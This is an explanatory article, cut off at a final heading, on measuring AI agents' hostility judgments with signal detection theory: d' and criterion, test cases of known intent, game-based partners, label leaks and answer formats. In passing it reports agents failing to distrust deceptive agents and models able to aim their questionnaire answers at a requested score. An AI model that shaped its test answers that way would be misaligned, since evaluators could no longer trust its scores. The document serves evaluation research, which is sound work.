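# Separating sensitivity from response bias when measuring AI agents' hostility judgments

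## Why a high rate of hostile readings has two possible causes

Signal detection theory describes mathematically how a judge sorts uncertain cases into two kinds. It gives one number for how well the judge tells the two kinds apart and another for how readily the judge gives one of the two answers. Psychologists have applied it to listeners detecting faint tones, radiologists reading X-rays and jurors weighing a defendant's guilt. It also applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) agent deciding whether the other agents it meets mean harm.

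An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to software tools, that pursues a task over many steps. Suppose a company uses one to buy supplies, and it exchanges messages with several hundred other firms' agents in a month. One of these asks twice for the company's budget ceiling. It may be filling in a badly designed form, or it may want to push the price up. The buying agent cannot see the other's purpose and must judge from its behaviour. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) tested a language model on a similar task, in which it had to pick out malicious intent from a series of interactions without any information specific to the team's task.

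A hostile reading is a judgment that another agent means harm, whether or not it does. The buying agent's judgment of another agent has four possible outcomes. Calling a hostile agent hostile is a hit, and calling it harmless is a miss. Calling a harmless agent hostile is a false alarm, and calling it harmless is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of hostile agents that the buying agent calls hostile, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of harmless agents that it calls hostile. The other two rates follow by subtraction (an agent that catches 69% of hostile agents misses 31%), so H and FA together describe the agent's whole performance.

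An agent can raise many false alarms because it confuses harmless behaviour with hostile behaviour, or because it distinguishes the two well but says "hostile" on thin evidence.

### Evidence and the cut-off

The theory assumes that each case gives the judge an amount of evidence, measured on a single scale. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in any child who scores 10 or more on a behaviour checklist. The score is the evidence and 10 is the cut-off. In most judgments, only the judge has access to this value, as when a juror senses how guilty a defendant seems.

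For the buying agent, the scale runs from no sign of hostility to overwhelming signs of it. Harmless agents vary on this scale because some are curt and some make odd requests, though most do neither. Their values form a bell curve around a low average. Hostile agents form a second bell curve around a higher average, and the two overlap because a patient, polite hostile agent can leave fewer signs than a curt harmless one. The judge says "hostile" whenever the evidence exceeds the cut-off, so the hit rate is the share of the hostile curve above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the harmless curve above it. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the curves overlap less.

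Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the judge cannot tell hostile from harmless. The criterion, c, measures response bias, which is any lean toward one answer. It is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages, also in standard deviations. At c = 0 the judge favours neither answer, at negative c it is readier to say "hostile", and at positive c it is readier to say "harmless".

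We can't observe the curves or the cut-off directly, but we can calculate their positions from the two rates. The calculation uses a function called z, which converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the centre, that has the proportion p of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below the centre, so z(.50) = 0. About 69% lies below a point half a standard deviation above the centre, so z(.69) ≈ 0.5, and by symmetry z(.31) ≈ −0.5. Likewise, z(.93) ≈ 1.5. Spreadsheets have the function built in; in Excel it is NORMSINV.

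If an agent calls 31% of harmless agents hostile, then 31% of the harmless curve lies above its cut-off, which must therefore sit half a standard deviation above the harmless average. That distance is −z(FA). If the same agent catches 93% of hostile agents, its cut-off must sit 1.5 standard deviations below the hostile average, a distance of z(H). The two distances add up to the gap between the averages:

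d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

The midpoint lies at half of d′ above the harmless average and the cut-off lies at −z(FA) above it. Subtracting the first from the second gives the criterion:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Both formulas assume that the curves are normal (the standard bell shape) and have equal spread. If either assumption fails, d′ changes as the cut-off moves, even though the overlap between the curves stays the same. Researchers can check these assumptions if they collect graded ratings, but not if they collect only "hostile" or "harmless" answers.

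### Two agents with the same false-alarm rate

Agent A calls 69% of hostile agents and 31% of harmless agents hostile. Its d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, and its c is −½ (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. Agent B calls 93% of hostile agents and 31% of harmless agents hostile. Its d′ is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, and its c is −½ (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5. Stanislaw and Todorov use agent B's figures, to more decimal places, as their worked example.

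Both agents misread 31% of the harmless agents they meet because both place the cut-off half a standard deviation above the average harmless agent. A's curves are only one standard deviation apart, so its cut-off is at the midpoint. A therefore favors neither answer, and its false alarms come from the overlap between the curves. B's curves are two standard deviations apart, so a neutral cut-off would be one standard deviation above the harmless average. B's cut-off is half a standard deviation lower than that, so B favors answering "hostile".

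The false-alarm rate alone cannot distinguish A from B, or either of them from a judge with no sensitivity. A judge that calls 31% of agents hostile at random also has a false-alarm rate of .31, with a d′ of 0 and a c of +0.5. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, differs between A and B, at 69% and 81% with equal numbers of hostile and harmless agents, but it also mixes the two causes. A judge with B's sensitivity and a much lower cut-off, at c = −1.27, would call 99% of hostile agents and 61% of harmless ones hostile, so it would be right 69% of the time, the same as A. Stanislaw and Todorov list the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, the difference between them and the proportion correct as measures that confound sensitivity with bias.

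What happens when somebody raises the cut-off by half a standard deviation shows why the diagnosis matters:

| Agent | H | FA | d′ | c | Accuracy if half the agents are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .69 | .31 | 1 | 0 | .69 |
| A, higher cut-off | .50 | .16 | 1 | 0.5 | .67 |
| B | .93 | .31 | 2 | −0.5 | .81 |
| B, higher cut-off | .84 | .16 | 2 | 0 | .84 |

Moving the cut-off lowers the false-alarm rate to 16% for both. B's hit rate drops 9 points, but its overall accuracy improves. A's hit rate drops 19 points, so it misses half of all hostile agents and becomes slightly less accurate overall. A needs to get better at telling the cases apart, for instance by practicing on cases and then learning the true answers. If practice raised its d′ to 2 and left c at 0, A would match the hit rate of .84 and false-alarm rate of .16 that B reaches by moving its cut-off. Practice would also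 help B, but with c unchanged, its d′ would have to rise to 3 to bring its false-alarm rate down to 16%.

Changing a language model's instructions may be enough to move its cut-off. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the two formulas to 13 language models that had to refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones. They varied the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's request. All 13 models were more ready to refuse under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering (an average c of 0.30 against 0.55), while the prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on d′. The study measured refusal, and a model's readiness to call another agent hostile could respond differently to changes in the prompt.

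The same problem arose earlier in industry and medicine. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias, and that remedies based on this diagnosis would fail if the cause were declining sensitivity. They also describe the alarm among radiologists in the 1940s when colleagues classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they used different cut-offs. Radiologists were then advised to read all images with a low cut-off and re-examine the positive ones with a high one.

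B's low cut-off is not necessarily a fault. If missing a hostile agent does far more harm than wrongly accusing a harmless one, a cut-off below the midpoint is the correct choice.

### Hostile attribution bias

Signal detection theory took its standard form in a 1966 book by David Green and John Swets. Psychologists first used it to study perception, asking subjects whether a tone was present in noise, which is where the labels "signal" and "noise" come from. In hostility judgments, the signal is a hostile agent.

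A separate line of psychology studies hostile attribution bias, which *Perceiving the evil eye* (Kuin, Masthoff and colleagues, 2017) describes as the tendency of aggression-prone people to infer hostile intent in others even when the circumstances are ambiguous. Most of the research is on children, who hear a story with ambiguous cues and say what the characters meant. *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues, 2019) pooled 111 studies with 29,272 participants and found a positive association between such attributions and aggression, though its size varied widely between studies. *Hostile attributional bias and aggressive behavior in global context* (Dodge, Malone and colleagues, 2015) found that children's hostile attribution scores predicted chronic aggressive behaviour problems even after controlling for earlier aggression.

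The word "bias" in "hostile attribution bias" has a broader meaning than response bias, which the criterion c measures. A child who hears an ambiguous story and answers "he did it on purpose" may read social cues poorly or may need little evidence to assume the worst. Answers to a story with no correct answer don't show which cause applies, because they yield only the share of hostile answers, and calculating d′ and c takes both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

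Some studies of people do report both rates. In *Mistrust and negative self‐esteem*, Martinez, Agostini and colleagues (2020) asked British adults how far they would trust ten computer-generated faces, five of which earlier raters had found trustworthy and five untrustworthy. Among the 1,121 people with usable data, those with more paranoid beliefs tended to lean toward distrust (a correlation of .20 in absolute value) and, more weakly, to be worse at telling the two kinds of face apart (.10). Ten faces per person give only rough estimates of bias and discrimination, and participants judged trust in a face rather than hostility.

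*Signal Detection on the Battlefield* (Becker, Mortensen and colleagues, 2011) tested 249 students who had first imagined being ambushed, taking revenge for a friend, or visiting a market. The students then saw a face with a letter flashed over it, E for enemy or F for friend, and knew that only the letter carried information. Both violent scenes strengthened the bias toward calling Arab men enemies, but d′ rose in the students who had imagined protecting themselves and fell in those who had imagined revenge. Two groups can therefore share a bias toward "enemy" and differ in how well they tell enemies from friends.

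### What counts as an excess

To say that an agent makes too many hostile readings is to compare it with something, and there are three candidates.

One standard is the agents' true intent, which the tester knows if they built the cases. If half the agents are hostile, A calls the correct share hostile, 50%, but often picks the wrong ones. B calls 62% hostile. Both raise false alarms about some harmless agents, but only B calls too many agents hostile overall.

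Another is the ideal observer, a hypothetical judge that makes the best possible decisions from its evidence, given how common hostile agents are and how bad each kind of error is. When the two curves overlap, even the ideal observer makes some errors, so a false-alarm rate above zero is not necessarily excessive. If hostile and harmless agents are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, the ideal cut-off is the midpoint. A's cut-off is already there, and B's is too low.

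Human judges are the third standard, and the easiest to find when nobody knows the truth. Agreement with people is a weaker standard than it seems, because people are biased too. The students in the battlefield experiment labeled angry faces as enemies more often than neutral ones, even though they knew that facial expression did not show who was an enemy.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared language models with people in this way and found that the models attributed less malice, contrary to the worry that AI is too suspicious. In one scenario, a physician discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided, and either reports it or keeps quiet. On a six-point scale, Gemma 4 12B rated the physician's intent to harm the colleague 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than human participants did. Nine other models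 also gave lower ratings than people did when the physician reported the fraud. In a parallel story about an insurance company, 8.5% to 16.3% of human participants wrote unprompted that the employee wanted to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues. Gemma wrote this in at most 1% of its answers, but in 55% to 93% when the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge.

The characters are fictional and have no true motive, so the comparison cannot show whether the people or the models judged better. It also concerns an onlooker's view of a whistleblower, and an agent may behave differently when it judges how others are treating it. Still, the language models in this comparison did not read more malice into the characters than people did.

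An expected excess of hostile readings does not always appear in humans either. Kuin and colleagues tested 71 violent offenders, 14 non-violent offenders and 32 prison employees on faces that ranged in fifteen steps from happy to angry. They found no clear statistical evidence that the violent offenders saw more anger, although some earlier studies had found such a difference.

AI agents can also be too trusting. *AVCORP* (2026), a paper on resisting deception, cites a 2026 finding by the AI company OpenAI that agents working toward a shared goal do not reliably distrust goals passed on by a deceptive agent. In signal detection terms, these failures are misses, and they have the same two possible causes as false alarms. The agent may not register the signs of deception, or it may register them but require stronger evidence before it answers "hostile".

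## Building cases with known intent and graded ambiguity

A tester who doesn't know which agents are hostile can't calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, and so can't calculate d′ or c. Records from real use seldom help, because a buying agent's message log shows what another firm's agent asked but not why. Testers therefore have to build cases whose intent they control, or find records from settings where the intent later became known.

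### The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire

Psychologists already have a test of hostile readings that doesn't rely on known intent. *The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire (AIHQ)* (Combs, Penn and colleagues, 2007) introduced it for research on paranoia, and *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the most widely used tools for assessing hostile attribution bias. It consists of 15 very short stories in which something unpleasant happens to the reader. In one, you walk past a bunch of teenagers at a mall and hear them start to laugh. Participants write down why the others acted that way, then rate whether it was on purpose (1 to 6), how angry it would make them (1 to 5) and how much they would blame the others (1 to 5). The average of these three ratings is the blame score. Finally,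 participants write how they would respond. Two raters score the written answers for hostility and aggression.

Combs and colleagues wrote 25 vignettes and had 200 students rate each one from 1 ("accidental") to 7 ("intentional"). They used the five with the highest averages (6.25 to 6.55) as the intentional vignettes, the five with the lowest (1.31 to 2.22) as the accidental ones, and the five closest to the midpoint (3.89 to 4.23) as the ambiguous ones. When 322 students took the finished questionnaire, the average blame score was 2.0 for accidental vignettes, 3.0 for ambiguous ones and 4.3 for intentional ones.

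In practice, researchers rely mostly on the ambiguous vignettes. Combs, Penn and colleagues (2009), in *Perceptions of hostility by persons with and without persecutory delusions*, gave all 15 vignettes to 32 psychiatric inpatients with persecutory delusions, 28 inpatients with other delusions and 50 students, but scored only the five ambiguous ones. The average blame score was 3.1 among patients with persecutory delusions, 2.4 among the other patients and 2.5 among the students. The characters in these vignettes, such as the teenagers at the mall, have no true intent, so blaming them is neither a hit nor a false alarm.

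Suppose a judge calls 69% of ambiguous vignettes hostile, and the vignettes lie, on average, exactly midway between the hostile and harmless curves on its evidence scale. Its cut-off must then be half a standard deviation below the midpoint, at c = −0.5. Agent B from the previous section has this cut-off and a d′ of 2. A judge with the same cut-off and a d′ of 0 would also call 69% of the vignettes hostile, but it would call 69% of hostile agents and 69% of harmless agents hostile too. The vignettes therefore give no information about d′. They determine c only if the midpoint assumption holds, because a judge with a neutral cut-off would also answer "hostile" 69% of the time if the vignettes looked to it half a standard deviation more hostile than the midpoint.

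The five intentional vignettes are too few to measure hits, and the five accidental ones are too few to measure false alarms. They are also too easy. The students' hostility scores on the accidental vignettes averaged 1.1 on a scale that starts at 1, so hardly anyone raised a false alarm. The labels also rest on what 200 students thought, so human judgment is again the standard.

### Sources of known intent

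One way to know the correct answer for each story is to write it in two versions, one in which the other agent means harm and one in which it doesn't, and to change only the details that bear on intent. Wu and Shi did something close to this when they added one sentence giving the whistleblowing employee a grudge. The tester has to define "hostile" first, because a deliberate act does not by itself establish an intention to cause harm, as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes. For example, a supplier's agent may deliberately ask for the budget ceiling because it wants to quote something affordable.

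The tester should also fix each case's label before the text is written. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) did this in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, where they chose the correct label for each of 887 test cases for 35 agents and then had a language model write the case to match. Their labels classified requests to an agent as legitimate, out of scope, abusive or malicious, which is related to judging another agent's motives but not the same task. If a finished story is unclear, the tester should discard it rather than relabel it to fit how it reads, because relabeling would make the truth depend on a reader's judgment, which is the thing being tested.

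The weakness of written cases is that the writer simply assigns the intent. The hostile version may contain too few signs of hostility for any judge to recognise it, or it may rely on stock villainous phrases that make it obvious to every judge. Either way, the score depends on the writing as much as on the judge.

Simulated partners avoid this problem because the tester sets their behaviour directly. Researchers usually do this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which both players get 6 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. The researchers generated records of play from four fixed strategies, including always defecting and tit-for-tat (copying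 the other player's last move), and trained classifiers to recognise the strategy from the moves. They knew the correct strategy for every training record because a program had produced the moves.

Several experiments have put language models in games with opponents of this kind. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model played thirty rounds against a fixed opponent without knowing how long the game would last. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025), the opponent defected at random with a probability that the researchers varied, so they could plot the model's defection rate against the opponent's. Both experiments looked at how models play, but a tester could use the same opponents and ask the model whether it thinks they mean harm.

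Knowing a player's policy doesn't establish whether its motive is hostile. A tit-for-tat player defects only to retaliate, and a player that always defects may just want more points. The tester therefore has to declare which policies count as hostile, and the result measures how well the agent recognises those policies.

A language model instructed to act as a hostile partner behaves more richly than the program, but its true intent is less certain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise the same problem for deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They think it is unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character on request intends to deceive anyone. They also warn that a prompt can change what a model believes, so an apparent lie may be an honest statement of a new belief. They suggest varying the situation to see whether the behaviour follows the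 supposed goal. For example, a dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet and then play in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and has no theory about what its owner believes. A tester could similarly check a simulated hostile partner by removing what it gains from the harm and seeing whether it still does harm.

The third source is games in which players have secret roles. In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the wolf team and the others try to identify them through discussion. The organisers know everyone's role, so each record includes the correct answers. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, had language models play 200 seven-player games and picked out 1,224 messages in which one player cast suspicion on another. They then had 40 open-weight (downloadable)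 model configurations take the place of a villager and rate other players from −3 (village) to +3 (wolf). Before reading the message, the models on average rated true wolves higher than true villagers. The gap was 0.80 points for the smallest models, with at most 4 billion parameters, and about 1.3 for models above 10 billion. These gaps have not been divided by the spread of the ratings, so they are not d′ values, but a tester could calculate d′ from the records.

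A player's role identifies only their team. *Looking Into The Past* (2026), a study of lies in the hidden-role game Avalon, stresses that good and evil players may both lie, so the role doesn't show which messages are lies. In the Werewolf variant used in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025), some roles change other players' cards during the night, so a player's final role can differ from the card they received. The labels follow the final role, and a player who doesn't know about a swap can say something false in good faith.

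Records with conversation are also scarce. *CSP4SDG* (2025) draws on 21 games of Avalon and 44 games of Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf, with detailed dialogue. A far larger collection of 12,699 Avalon games records roles, votes and quests. Finally, all the players know that some of them are hostile and that the point of the game is to find them. Yang and colleagues caution that accusations are unusually frequent and prominent in Werewolf, and that cooperative tasks may work differently. A buying agent that meets mostly honest suppliers works under very different conditions.

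### Grading ambiguity without asking the judge

Clearly hostile and clearly harmless cases give little information about where a judge's cut-off lies, because most cut-offs classify them correctly. A test also needs cases in between, in a known order, and something other than the agent under test must set that order. If a tester sorted the cases by how often the agent called them hostile, its "hostile" answers would become steadily more frequent along the scale however poor its judgment was. A second language model is a better grader, but it may share the agent's mistakes if both were trained on similar text.

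The 200 students who rated the questionnaire's vignettes provided an independent ordering of them. Their ratings measure how intentional an act looks to students, which is useful for comparing an agent with people. But an average near 4 can mean that everyone was unsure, or that half were sure of an accident and half were sure of malice, so researchers should keep the spread of the ratings as well as the average.

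A simulated game allows stronger grading because the tester sets the probabilities that generate the partner's moves, and so can calculate exactly how much any record of play favours "hostile" over "harmless". This isn't possible for a Werewolf conversation, where hostile players also plant false evidence. In Yang and colleagues' study, models raised their suspicion of a player who was accused outright by an average of 0.74 points when the accuser was a wolf and 0.98 when the accuser was a villager.

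### What a perfect judge would make of five rounds

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a harmless partner could intend to cooperate every time but defect by accident in 10% of rounds. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) used the same error rate in some matches, where each action had a 10% chance of being flipped to its opposite. A hostile partner could defect in 70% of rounds and cooperate in the rest, perhaps to avoid suspicion. Each round is independent, and the agent sees the moves but not the reasons for them.

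The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the partner's moves are if it is hostile than if it is harmless. For a defection the ratio is .70/.10 = 7. For a cooperation it is .30/.90 = 1/3. Ratios from separate rounds multiply, so their logarithms add. Each defection adds ln 7 ≈ 1.95 to the log-likelihood ratio, and each cooperation adds ln (1/3), which means that it subtracts about 1.10. With k defections in five rounds the total is

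1.95k − 1.10(5 − k)

A positive total favours "hostile" and a negative one "harmless". The order of the moves doesn't affect the total, so five rounds can produce only six values.

| Defections in five rounds | Log-likelihood ratio | Probability if harmless | Probability if hostile | Chance that the partner is hostile, if half are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.49 | .590 | .002 | less than 1% |
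| 1 | −2.45 | .328 | .028 | 8% |
| 2 | +0.60 | .073 | .132 | 64% |
| 3 | +3.64 | .008 | .309 | 97% |
| 4 | +6.69 | less than .001 | .360 | over 99% |
| 5 | +9.73 | less than .001 | .168 | over 99% |

The ideal observer here knows both defection rates. If hostile and harmless partners are equally common and the two kinds of error are equally bad, it judges a partner hostile whenever the total is above zero, which happens at two or more defections. Adding the rows for two to five defections gives a hit rate of about .97 and a false-alarm rate of about .08. Nearly all the false alarms come from harmless partners that defected exactly twice.

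No judge that sees the same five moves can catch 97% of hostile partners while accusing fewer than 8% of harmless ones. A stricter rule, which calls a partner hostile only at three or more defections, brings the false-alarm rate below 1% but lowers the hit rate to 84%. The ideal observer's error rate therefore shows how much error is unavoidable with this evidence. Suppose an agent on this test has agent B's rates, 93% hits and 31% false alarms. When half the partners are hostile, the agent is wrong about 19% of the time and the ideal observer is wrong 5.6% of the time. Somewhat under a third of the agent's errors are therefore unavoidable, and the rest come from the agent's own judgment.

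The standard formulas give the ideal observer a d′ of 3.26 and a c of −0.24, even though it has no bias, because counts of defections in five rounds don't follow the normal distributions the formulas assume. On cases like these, a tester should compare an agent's c with −0.24 instead of 0. Otherwise, an agent with the same c as the ideal observer would look slightly too ready to say "hostile".

The comparison is fair only if the agent has the same information as the ideal observer. An agent that doesn't know how often harmless partners defect by accident must guess, and some of its errors will come from a bad guess. The tester can give the rates in the instructions, or deliberately omit them and treat the agent's assumptions as part of what the test measures. The simple sum also requires that both partners ignore what the agent does. If the hostile partner played tit-for-tat, the agent could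 have provoked a run of defections itself.

A tester can use the same arithmetic to set the difficulty in advance. With ten rounds, the best rule is to answer "hostile" at four or more defections, which gives a hit rate of .99 and a false-alarm rate of .01. If a stealthier hostile partner defects in only 40% of rounds, the ideal observer over five rounds still answers "hostile" at two or more defections and still misclassifies 8% of harmless partners, but it detects only 66% of hostile ones.

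### FLIPACT, a construction to copy

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply the same idea to written questions. They built FLIPACT, a test of whether language models can tell when an action is warranted. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, then asks whether using the tool is wise. The questions don't involve hostility, but the same method can be used to write ones that do.

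The state of the world is a whole number, v, on a physical scale such as moisture, with the normal state at 0. A tool moves the state in one direction (δ = +1 or −1) by a size of one to three steps (μ). The evidence score is how much closer to normal the tool brings the state:

ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

The right answer is "Yes" if ΔU is above zero and "No" otherwise. The word "slightly", "very" or "dangerously" in a question indicates the size of the problem. Language models helped judge what each tool does, but the answers come from the rule.

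Dong and colleagues arrange many of the questions in groups of four, called quads. In one quad, a humidifier adds two steps of moisture and an industrial dehumidifier removes three.

| State of the room | Humidifier | Industrial dehumidifier |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry (v = −2) | ΔU = +2, Yes | ΔU = −3, No |
| Dangerously wet (v = +3) | ΔU = −2, No | ΔU = +3, Yes |

All four questions require the same knowledge of what the two machines do and what the room needs, and only the state of the room changes the answer. A model that uses the humidifier's purpose but ignores the state of the room will favour "Yes" equally in both rows. A model that uses the state but answers "Yes" too readily may also answer "Yes" in both rows, but it will favour "Yes" more strongly for the dry room. These two failures would be hard to tell apart with unpaired questions.

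The final set has 1,880 questions, of which 840 belong to a complete quad. Each of the 180 situations has as many "Yes" as "No" questions, so the situation alone doesn't predict the answer. Every question about a tool that needs a supply, such as mains electricity, mentions whether the supply is available, because mentioning it only when it was missing would have given away the answer.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether the wording gives the answer away in some way they had missed. They trained a simple classifier on the words of some of the questions and tested it on situations it had not seen. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "Yes" question above a random "No" question, was .498, where .5 is pure guessing. Before training, they removed from the training questions every tool that also appeared in the test. Otherwise, the classifier could have learned to link a tool's name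 to the answer for the opposite state, which is the wrong answer in the test, and scored misleadingly low.

The weak point is the judgment of what each tool does. A language model that had no part in the construction relabeled 150 tools and chose the original size band for only 67% of them, though it was never more than one band off. Dong and colleagues then altered the labels at random at the same rate of disagreement and recalculated everything. The ranking of models barely changed, but every model's estimated criterion moved toward saying "Yes". Errors in the labels can therefore look like bias in the judge, and a tester should run the same simulation before drawing conclusions from a small bias.

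Hostility has no physical law to supply the rule, so the tester must write one. Say the buying agent works through a broker, and that the broker always confirms the buyer's requests and knows that ignoring them will cost the buyer money. The tester defines knowingly acting against a request as hostile. A quad then looks like this:

| The buyer's request | Broker sends the budget to suppliers | Broker keeps the budget from suppliers |
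|---|---|---|
| Keep the budget confidential | Hostile | Harmless |
| Send the budget to suppliers | Harmless | Hostile |

An agent that treats any sharing of its budget as an attack, whatever it asked for, calls both cases in the left column hostile and both in the right column harmless. It scores one hit and one false alarm on the left, and one miss and one correct rejection on the right, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both .5 and its d′ is 0. To grade the cases by ambiguity, the tester can show five such requests, each of which a harmless broker breaks with 10% probability and a hostile broker with 70%. The log-likelihood ratios from the game then apply unchanged.

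### Leaked labels and familiar items

A leak is any feature that correlates with the label in the test cases but has nothing to do with intent. For example, the hostile stories may be longer, come from a different language model, or give the hostile character a more sinister name. An agent that relies on such a feature gets a high d′ on the test but a lower one in use. The names of moves in a game can also be leaks, since "betray" sounds hostile even when the betrayal is an accident. Huynh and colleagues called the two moves "Option A" and "Option B" and kept moral language out of the instructions.

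Harmless cases should also contain some alarming material, because otherwise the agent can judge hostility by alarming words alone. Copty and colleagues mention NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain trigger words typical of prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system). They also point out that analysing such an attack may be a legitimate task for a security agent, while a travel-planning agent that followed the attack's instructions would be at fault.

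A word-based classifier like the one Dong and colleagues used is an easy way to check for leaks, but it can find only simple ones. In a quad, each word appears equally often in hostile and harmless cases, so accuracy above chance suggests that the writing introduced an unintended cue. In game records, the classifier should see only the surrounding text, because the moves are legitimate evidence.

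The test items may also have been in a model's training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four published questionnaires about personality, values and morals. When the key word of an item was blanked out, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. The models could nearly always identify the trait an item measures, but this is weaker evidence of memorization, since the trait can often be inferred from the item itself. More worrying for a tester, models could choose their answers to produce a score the researchers requested. On a five-point scale, GPT-5 missed the requested score by 0.10 points on average, compared with about 1.7 for random answers.

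The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire was not among the four, but many studies have used it since it was published in 2007. A model that recognises the vignette about teenagers at the mall may know which answer counts as paranoid and avoid it. Rewording the vignettes would help only if the model didn't recognise the new versions. Public records of hidden-role games carry a similar risk, because a model may remember who the wolves were. New records from simulated partners are much safer. A model can't memorise the right answer to a record with two defections in five rounds, because 36% of such records come from harmless partners when half of all partners are hostile.

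## Collecting answers and calculating the two numbers

Once the cases are built, the tester shows each one to the agent and records its judgment. The tester has to choose the form of that judgment before collecting any answers, because the form limits what can be calculated from them.

### Four kinds of answer

The simplest question is "Does this agent mean harm? Answer Yes or No." It works with open-weight models and with closed ones, which can be queried only through their owner's interface. The answers give one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, which are enough to calculate d′ and c.

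Some replies will be neither "Yes" nor "No", and the tester's rule for them affects the result. Dong and colleagues took the first "yes" or "no" in each reply and dropped replies that contained neither, which happened at most once per model in 1,880 questions. Gupta and Tanwisuth let their models reply freely and used another language model to sort the replies into refusals and five other kinds. They counted everything except a refusal as a failure to refuse, so a clarifying question counted the same as full compliance. In a hostility test, that rule would count "I would ask why it needs the figure" as "harmless". An agent that often replied this way would get a higher c and look reluctant to say "hostile". The tester can do the calculation twice, with such replies counted as "harmless" and with them left out, and report both results if they differ.

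Yes/no answers also reveal little about a judge with an extreme cut-off. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked four commercial models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. No model called more than 16% of the AI-written messages AI with any of the five prompts. The models also rated their confidence, and the larger models' ratings contained information missing from their verdicts. The AUC of the ratings is the chance that a random AI message got a more AI-like rating than a random human one. It was between .69 and .90 for Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the prompt, but between .20 and .34 for GPT-5.4-mini, so that model tended to rate the human messages as more AI-like.

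A confidence rating is worth collecting from any model, closed or open. If the agent answers "hostile" or "harmless" and rates its confidence from 1 to 3, its answers fall into six classes, from "harmless, certain" to "hostile, certain". *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* describes this scheme for a study of human reasoning. The tester can treat each of the five boundaries as a cut-off and calculate its hit rate and false-alarm rate. These five points lie on the judge's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which shows the hit and false-alarm rates a judge can reach at one sensitivity by moving its cut-off. The AUC is the area under this curve, so it doesn't depend on where the judge puts its cut-off.

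With an open-weight model, the tester can get a much finer scale by reading the probability the model gives each next word. If the model puts 60% on "hostile" and 20% on "harmless", the log-odds of "hostile" are ln(.60/.20) ≈ 1.10. A model that always picks the more likely word answers "hostile" when the log-odds are above zero, so zero is its cut-off. Laubrock added up the probabilities of the different spellings of each answer word and excluded conditions from the main comparisons if a model put less than 30% of its probability on the two words together. Dong and colleagues used a similar measure only where its sign matched at least 99% of the model's answers. A tester can do the same with a closed model only if the owner's interface returns these probabilities.

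Log-odds read at the first word of the reply measure a judgment made without written reasoning, but many agents reason before they answer. Dong and colleagues compared ten models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning improved sensitivity in the four models with at most 4 billion parameters and in none of the larger ones. It also made four of the ten models significantly more inclined to answer "Yes". An agent that reasons in use should therefore also reason during the test.

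The fourth option is a forced choice. The tester shows the agent two partners, one hostile and one harmless, and asks which is the hostile one. A general readiness to say "hostile" applies to both partners equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the curves are normal and equally wide, the share of correct choices gives the sensitivity:

d′ = √2 × z(share correct)

The √2 appears because the agent compares two uncertain values, and the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times that of either value. Agent A, with a d′ of 1, would choose correctly 76% of the time, and agent B, with a d′ of 2, 92% of the time. These percentages are also their AUCs, so the same formula turns an AUC from ratings or log-odds into a d′.

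In forced choice, an agent may still lean toward the partner it sees first, so the tester should show each pair in both orders. Forced choice gives no value for c, and it tells the agent that exactly one of the two partners is hostile, which a buying agent never knows. The task can also be too easy. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, gave three small language models factual questions with four possible answers. Two of them chose correctly 97.5% and 94.5% of the time, and near 100% a tiny change in accuracy changes d′ a lot. Cacioli recommends making the wrong options hard enough to keep accuracy between 70% and 85%.

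For a closed model, a good combination is a yes/no answer with a confidence rating for every case, plus a forced choice on the same cases as a check on d′.

### Separating suspicion from a preference for a word

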